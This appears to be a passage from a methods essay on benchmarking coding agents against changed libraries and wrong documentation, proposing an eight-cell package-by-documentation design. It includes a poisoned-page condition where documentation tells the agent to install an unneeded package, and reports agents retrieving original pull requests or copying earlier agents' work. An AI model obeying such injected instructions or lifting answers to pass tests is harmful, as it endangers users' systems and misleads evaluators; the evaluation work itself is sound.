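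Invented changes are less realistic than real ones. Liu and colleagues found it very difficult to invent creative and realistic updates, and they had trouble testing functions that need an elaborate set-up, such as a simulated web server. Invented changes can also enter training data once researchers publish them. A model trained after 2024 may have read about the imaginary `reverse` option, yet *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) still tested a small Qwen 3 model on the benchmark.

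One remedy is to leave part of the change undecided until the test begins. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of agents' memory between sessions, generates random strings at that point and includes them in the hidden requirements. A library test could similarly give a new parameter a random name, though this would make the API look odd.

Programs can also change much larger systems. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, represented an online shop as a graph whose points are kinds of data, such as users and orders, and whose links are the tools that lead from one to another. A model-driven program added features to the shop, then added shortcuts between existing data, and then removed some tools. At each step it updated the code, data and tests together. From one shop with 51 tools, the program produced 200 linked versions and 3,000 tasks. In 96% of the versions, the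 tests revealed no faults in the tools' code.

GPT-5 completed 77% of the steps in its tasks before the removals and 45% afterwards. Its average number of tool calls rose from 14.9 to 20.6 because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Part of the drop in completion may come from harder tasks, since Li and colleagues generated new tasks for each version, although they present such comparisons as isolating one ability. A stricter comparison would keep the same tasks and change only the environment.

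They also gave agents records or summaries of work on an earlier version of the shop. Most agents then made fewer tool calls, but many completed less. Outdated knowledge can therefore come from an agent's notes as well as its training, so an evaluation of knowledge from training should start every run without notes.

### Private and disguised libraries

Companies' internal libraries are rarely in public training data, so a model has to learn them from documentation. A private library can remain useful as a test for years, but other researchers can't repeat the test unless the owner shares the library. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two public libraries as stand-ins, ndonnx and numba-cuda, which came out in 2024 and kept changing through 2025. Like other public libraries, these become less useful for the test over time because newer models may have trained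 on them.

Zhang and colleagues gave models a full description of every function each task needed. On 187 numba-cuda tasks, the descriptions raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 30.0% to 39.0%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 35.9% to 44.2%. Some models succeeded without the descriptions by writing the required operation themselves instead of calling the library. Models that did have the descriptions sometimes failed because they didn't apply them. For example, one small model was told that `ndonnx.multiply` needs at least one ndonnx array, but it left out the conversion that would have supplied one.

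*SE-Bench* (2026) disguises NumPy as a new library by renaming the functions, having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the documentation, and wrapping the arrays so that familiar shortcuts such as `.mean()` don't work. It keeps a task only if three models could all solve it with ordinary NumPy, so a model that fails with the disguised version is unlikely to have failed because the problem itself was too hard. But a model that recognises NumPy underneath can still use what it knows about how the functions behave.

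Unfamiliar libraries have a more basic drawback for studying library upgrades. A model that has never seen a library has no outdated knowledge of it, so the test measures whether the model can learn from documentation, but not whether documentation can override what it learned in training.

### Eight combinations of package and documentation

Invented changes are best for controlled experiments because researchers can alter one behaviour and leave everything else alone. They can then use a smaller set of real changes from after the cutoff to check whether the results carry over.

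Suppose researchers make a copy of NumPy in which `argsort` puts the largest value first instead of the smallest, then ask an agent for the positions of the three cheapest products in a list. The usual code, which takes the first three positions from `argsort`, is right with ordinary NumPy, but with the altered copy it runs without an error and returns the three most expensive products. The held-out tests run against the installed package, so that package determines which code is correct.

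The researchers write one page describing the ordinary function and another describing the altered one. Each page is correct for one package and wrong for the other, so a model's preference for one style of writing can't explain the results. Xu and Wu used a similar safeguard when they tested outdated instruction files. Across their 40 projects, each coding convention appeared sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code.

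| Documentation | Ordinary package | Altered package |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Memory is right | Memory is wrong, and the agent has to inspect or test |
| Correct | Memory and the page are right | Memory is wrong, and the page is right |
| Mistaken | Memory is right, and the page is wrong | Memory and the page agree, and both are wrong |
| Poisoned | Memory and the page are right about sorting, but the page also requests a harmful action | Memory is wrong, and the page is right about sorting but also requests a harmful action |

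The poisoned page could ask the agent to install a package that the task does not need. The researchers would supply this package, which would be harmless and record each installation. The rest of the page would be correct, so an agent that ignored the whole page would lose useful information.

Three scores describe each cell:

```
success   = runs that pass the held-out tests without a forbidden action / all runs
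following = runs whose code relies on the behaviour the page describes / all runs
attack    = runs that take the forbidden action / all runs
```

The score for following documentation applies only where documentation is present, and the attack score applies only where it is poisoned. To measure following without using a model as a judge, the researchers run each finished program with both the altered copy and ordinary NumPy. Code that works only with the altered copy relies on the new order, and code that works only with ordinary NumPy relies on the old one. Code that works with both may check the order or avoid `argsort`.

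Without documentation, success with the ordinary package mainly shows what an agent remembers, while success with the altered package shows what it can discover. Researchers can measure the benefit of documentation by how much success rises when they add a correct page, and its harm by how much success falls when they add a mistaken one. In the poisoned cells, they should report task success and attack results together, because an agent that refuses the whole task would get a perfect attack score without being useful.

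An agent that relies only on memory would pass only where the ordinary package is installed, and one that trusts every page would pass only where the page is correct. When the altered package comes with the old page, memory and documentation support the same wrong answer, so only an agent that checks the package would pass. This cell is the most informative of the eight because the same situation arises when nobody updates the documentation after a release.

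The agent must be able to read the package's source or run code. Otherwise it cannot tell a mistaken page from a correct one, and its score would reflect how suspicious it is rather than how well it judges the pages. Every page should also show the installed version's number. If the mistaken page showed a different version, an agent could reject it from the label alone, which is a useful but separate skill.

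### An invented example with two agents

The figures for agents A and B below are invented to show how the choice of documentation can change a ranking. Agent A follows documentation 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Agent B follows it 85% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Suppose that following a correct page or rejecting a wrong one always leads to correct code, and that the opposite choices always lead to wrong code. If w is the share of documentation that is wrong, the success rates are:

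```
A = 0.95 × (1 − w) + 0.05 × w = 0.95 − 0.90 × w
B = 0.85 × (1 − w) + 0.70 × w = 0.85 − 0.15 × w
```

The two are equal when 0.10 = 0.75 × w, which gives a w of 13.3%. Agent A leads below that share and agent B leads above it:

| Share of documentation that is wrong | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| 13.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 30% | 68.0% | 80.5% |

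A benchmark that supplies only correct documentation would put agent A ten points ahead, even though A doesn't distinguish correct pages from wrong ones and B's following rate differs by 55 points between them. A simple average over correct and wrong pages would err in the other direction, putting B far ahead by treating half of all documentation as wrong. Evaluators should therefore publish the score for each cell and let users apply their own estimate of w.

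Agent A would lead whether the error rate was 1.3%, as Treude and Baltes reported for references in instruction files, or 11%, as Xu, Wahab and colleagues reported for function descriptions. But such estimates are uncertain, because neither study measured the pages that agents consult during upgrades. Errors may be more common in those pages because the code has just changed.

The crossing point also depends on what happens after an agent rejects a page. If rejecting a wrong page led to correct code only half the time, B would not overtake A until 23.5% of documentation was wrong. The relative harm of each kind of error matters too. If being misled did twice as much harm as ignoring a correct page, B would be better above 7.1%. If it did ten times as much, as a malicious package might, B would be better above 1.5%.

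### Recording which evidence the agent used

The scores show whether documentation changed the result, but an evaluator also needs to know what the agent looked at. Orlanski and colleagues sorted the commands their agents ran on library files into searches, listings, introspection (querying the running program for a package's contents), and reading of documentation, examples or source code. In a check of 60 commands, the automatic labels matched human labels for 59. An evaluator should also log the version of each page and whether the agent opened it before or after writing its first code.

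Memory influences what an agent reads. In Orlanski and colleagues' study, between 64% and 87% of the terms agents used to search a library looked like names from code, and at most 20% shared a word with the task. The agents were largely looking up functions they already expected to find. Such a search can confirm that a remembered function still exists, but it may miss a replacement with a different name.

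A log can't prove that the agent used what it opened. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna searched a text-search library for its word-stemming tool but cut the output off after 100 lines, so it missed the relevant ones. It concluded that the library had no such tool and scored zero. A simple log would show that the agent had searched the right library for the right word.

An agent's own account is even weaker evidence. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), agents claimed to know some projects' published tests before they had opened any code or tests. The paper treats these statements as claims of familiarity, which do not establish that the agent knew anything. Comparing cells gives better evidence, because if the task, package and agent stay the same and only the page changes, a consistent difference in the code must come from the page.

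Evaluators could also compare these logs with ordinary coding sessions to see how closely a test resembles real work. Gao (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real coding sessions in which agents dealt with documentation 3,033 times. API references accounted for only 1.3% of these interactions, while agents' instruction files and working notes made up 60.5%. An evaluation that puts an API page in every prompt measures how well agents use the page, but not whether they would have opened it. To measure both, evaluators could run each test that supplies the correct page twice, once with the page in the prompt and once with it in a folder.

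### Keeping the answers out of reach

An agent can also pass by finding someone else's solution. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, reports that in an audit of an early version, 31% of runs had retrieved the original pull request, even though the project's identity was hidden. In another 6%, agents copied earlier agents' work from the shared machine. After the audit, every run started in a fresh environment without internet access.

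Cutting off the internet also removes documentation that an agent could properly use. Luo and colleagues therefore blocked only the project's own pages and removed later changes from its history. For invented changes, the evaluator can supply every page locally and block internet access entirely. Real projects are harder to isolate because a later commit may contain a similar repair. Fujii and colleagues accepted this risk because excluding projects with later commits would have left only unmaintained ones.

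None of these measures removes what a model learned in training. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful changes with the original developers' changes and found too little overlap to suggest word-for-word copying. That check works best for long changes. Half of the repairs in Fujii and colleagues' 100 projects needed two lines or fewer, and an agent could easily write the same lines as the developer without remembering them.

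### Tests and judges

Held-out tests have to exercise the behaviour that changed, even if the change raises no error. Benchmarks drawn from real changes contain few of these silent changes. In Misra and colleagues' GitChameleon, changes in behaviour were the rarest type and changes to arguments or attributes were the most common, so a high score mostly reflects how well an agent handles changes that raise an error. An evaluator should therefore report results on silent changes separately, and confirm that each test fails when the program relies on the old behaviour.

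Some questions, such as whether the agent warned the user about a conflict, still have to be answered by reading the agent's reply. Xu and Wu had Claude Opus 5.5 judge this from the final replies, without telling it which version of the instructions the agent had received. Even so, a reply may reveal the condition, as happened in Liu and colleagues' plugin study when reports mentioned the skill.

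Models label what an agent did more reliably than they explain why it failed. Luo and colleagues compared pairs of labels for the same run and found that Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.86 for actions such as reading documentation or running tests, but was 0.52 for the causes of failure. It is therefore safer to build scores from logs and executed tests, and to have people check a sample of any remaining judgements.

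### Repeated runs and fair comparisons

Agents don't always do the same thing twice, so each cell needs several runs. With 100 tasks and one run each, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. An agent that resists all 30 attacks in a cell could still fall for nearly 10% of such attacks in the long run.

The eight cells for `argsort` are not independent, because they share a task and a library. The evaluator should keep them together when calculating uncertainty, for example by resampling whole APIs instead of single runs. Xu and Wu did this with whole projects.

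Giving two agents the same tasks allows a paired comparison, which looks only at the tasks where their results differ. Luo and colleagues compared every two of their ten model-harness combinations this way, correcting for the 45 comparisons. For GPT-5.5, they found no evidence of a difference between Copilot CLI and Codex. The model scored 14.8 points higher in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code, with an interval of 8.3 to 21.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference.

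The harness and settings should stay the same across all eight cells, because both can affect scores. Orlanski and colleagues also tested how well agents design libraries, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 out of 100 in one harness and 39.9 in another. GPT-5.6 Luna opened an average of two library files per task at low reasoning effort and about 15 at high effort, and its pass rate rose from 51.4% to 84.5%. How a page reaches the model should also stay the same, since moving the same text from an instruction file to a tool's output could change the result.

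### The case for a simpler benchmark

A benchmark like GitChameleon tests the code a model writes and reports one number. The result is easy to understand, and the test is easy to repeat for every new model, although preparing GitChameleon's 328 problems took more than 350 hours. The crossed design would take 2,400 runs for each agent, with three runs for each of 100 APIs in each of eight cells. Researchers would also have to write the altered packages and pages.

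A simpler evaluation with fewer cells also allows more tasks in each cell on a fixed budget, and using real tasks avoids the awkwardness of invented ones. If an evaluation is full of false pages, agents might notice and doubt what they read more than they would in real work. A developer choosing an agent may reasonably care only about how many upgrades it completes, wherever its knowledge came from.

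For that developer, a pass rate on recent real upgrades is the right measure, and the crossed design should not replace it. But the pass rate reflects the mix of familiar changes and good documentation in that benchmark, so it can't predict results when a new release makes the model's knowledge obsolete or when the documentation is wrong. If all the documentation is correct, a larger benchmark will only measure agent A's lead more precisely.

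A reduced version would answer most of the question with three cells: the altered package with a correct page, the altered package with an incorrect page, and the ordinary package with an incorrect page. An agent that believes every page would pass only with the correct one, an agent that relies on memory would pass only with the ordinary package, and an agent that checks would pass in all three. With 100 APIs and three runs per cell, this would take 900 runs. Each run should start in a fresh session so the agent can't learn from one incorrect page to expect another. Poisoned pages would still need a separate test, because an agent that catches an accidental error about sorting may still install any package named in a page's instructions.
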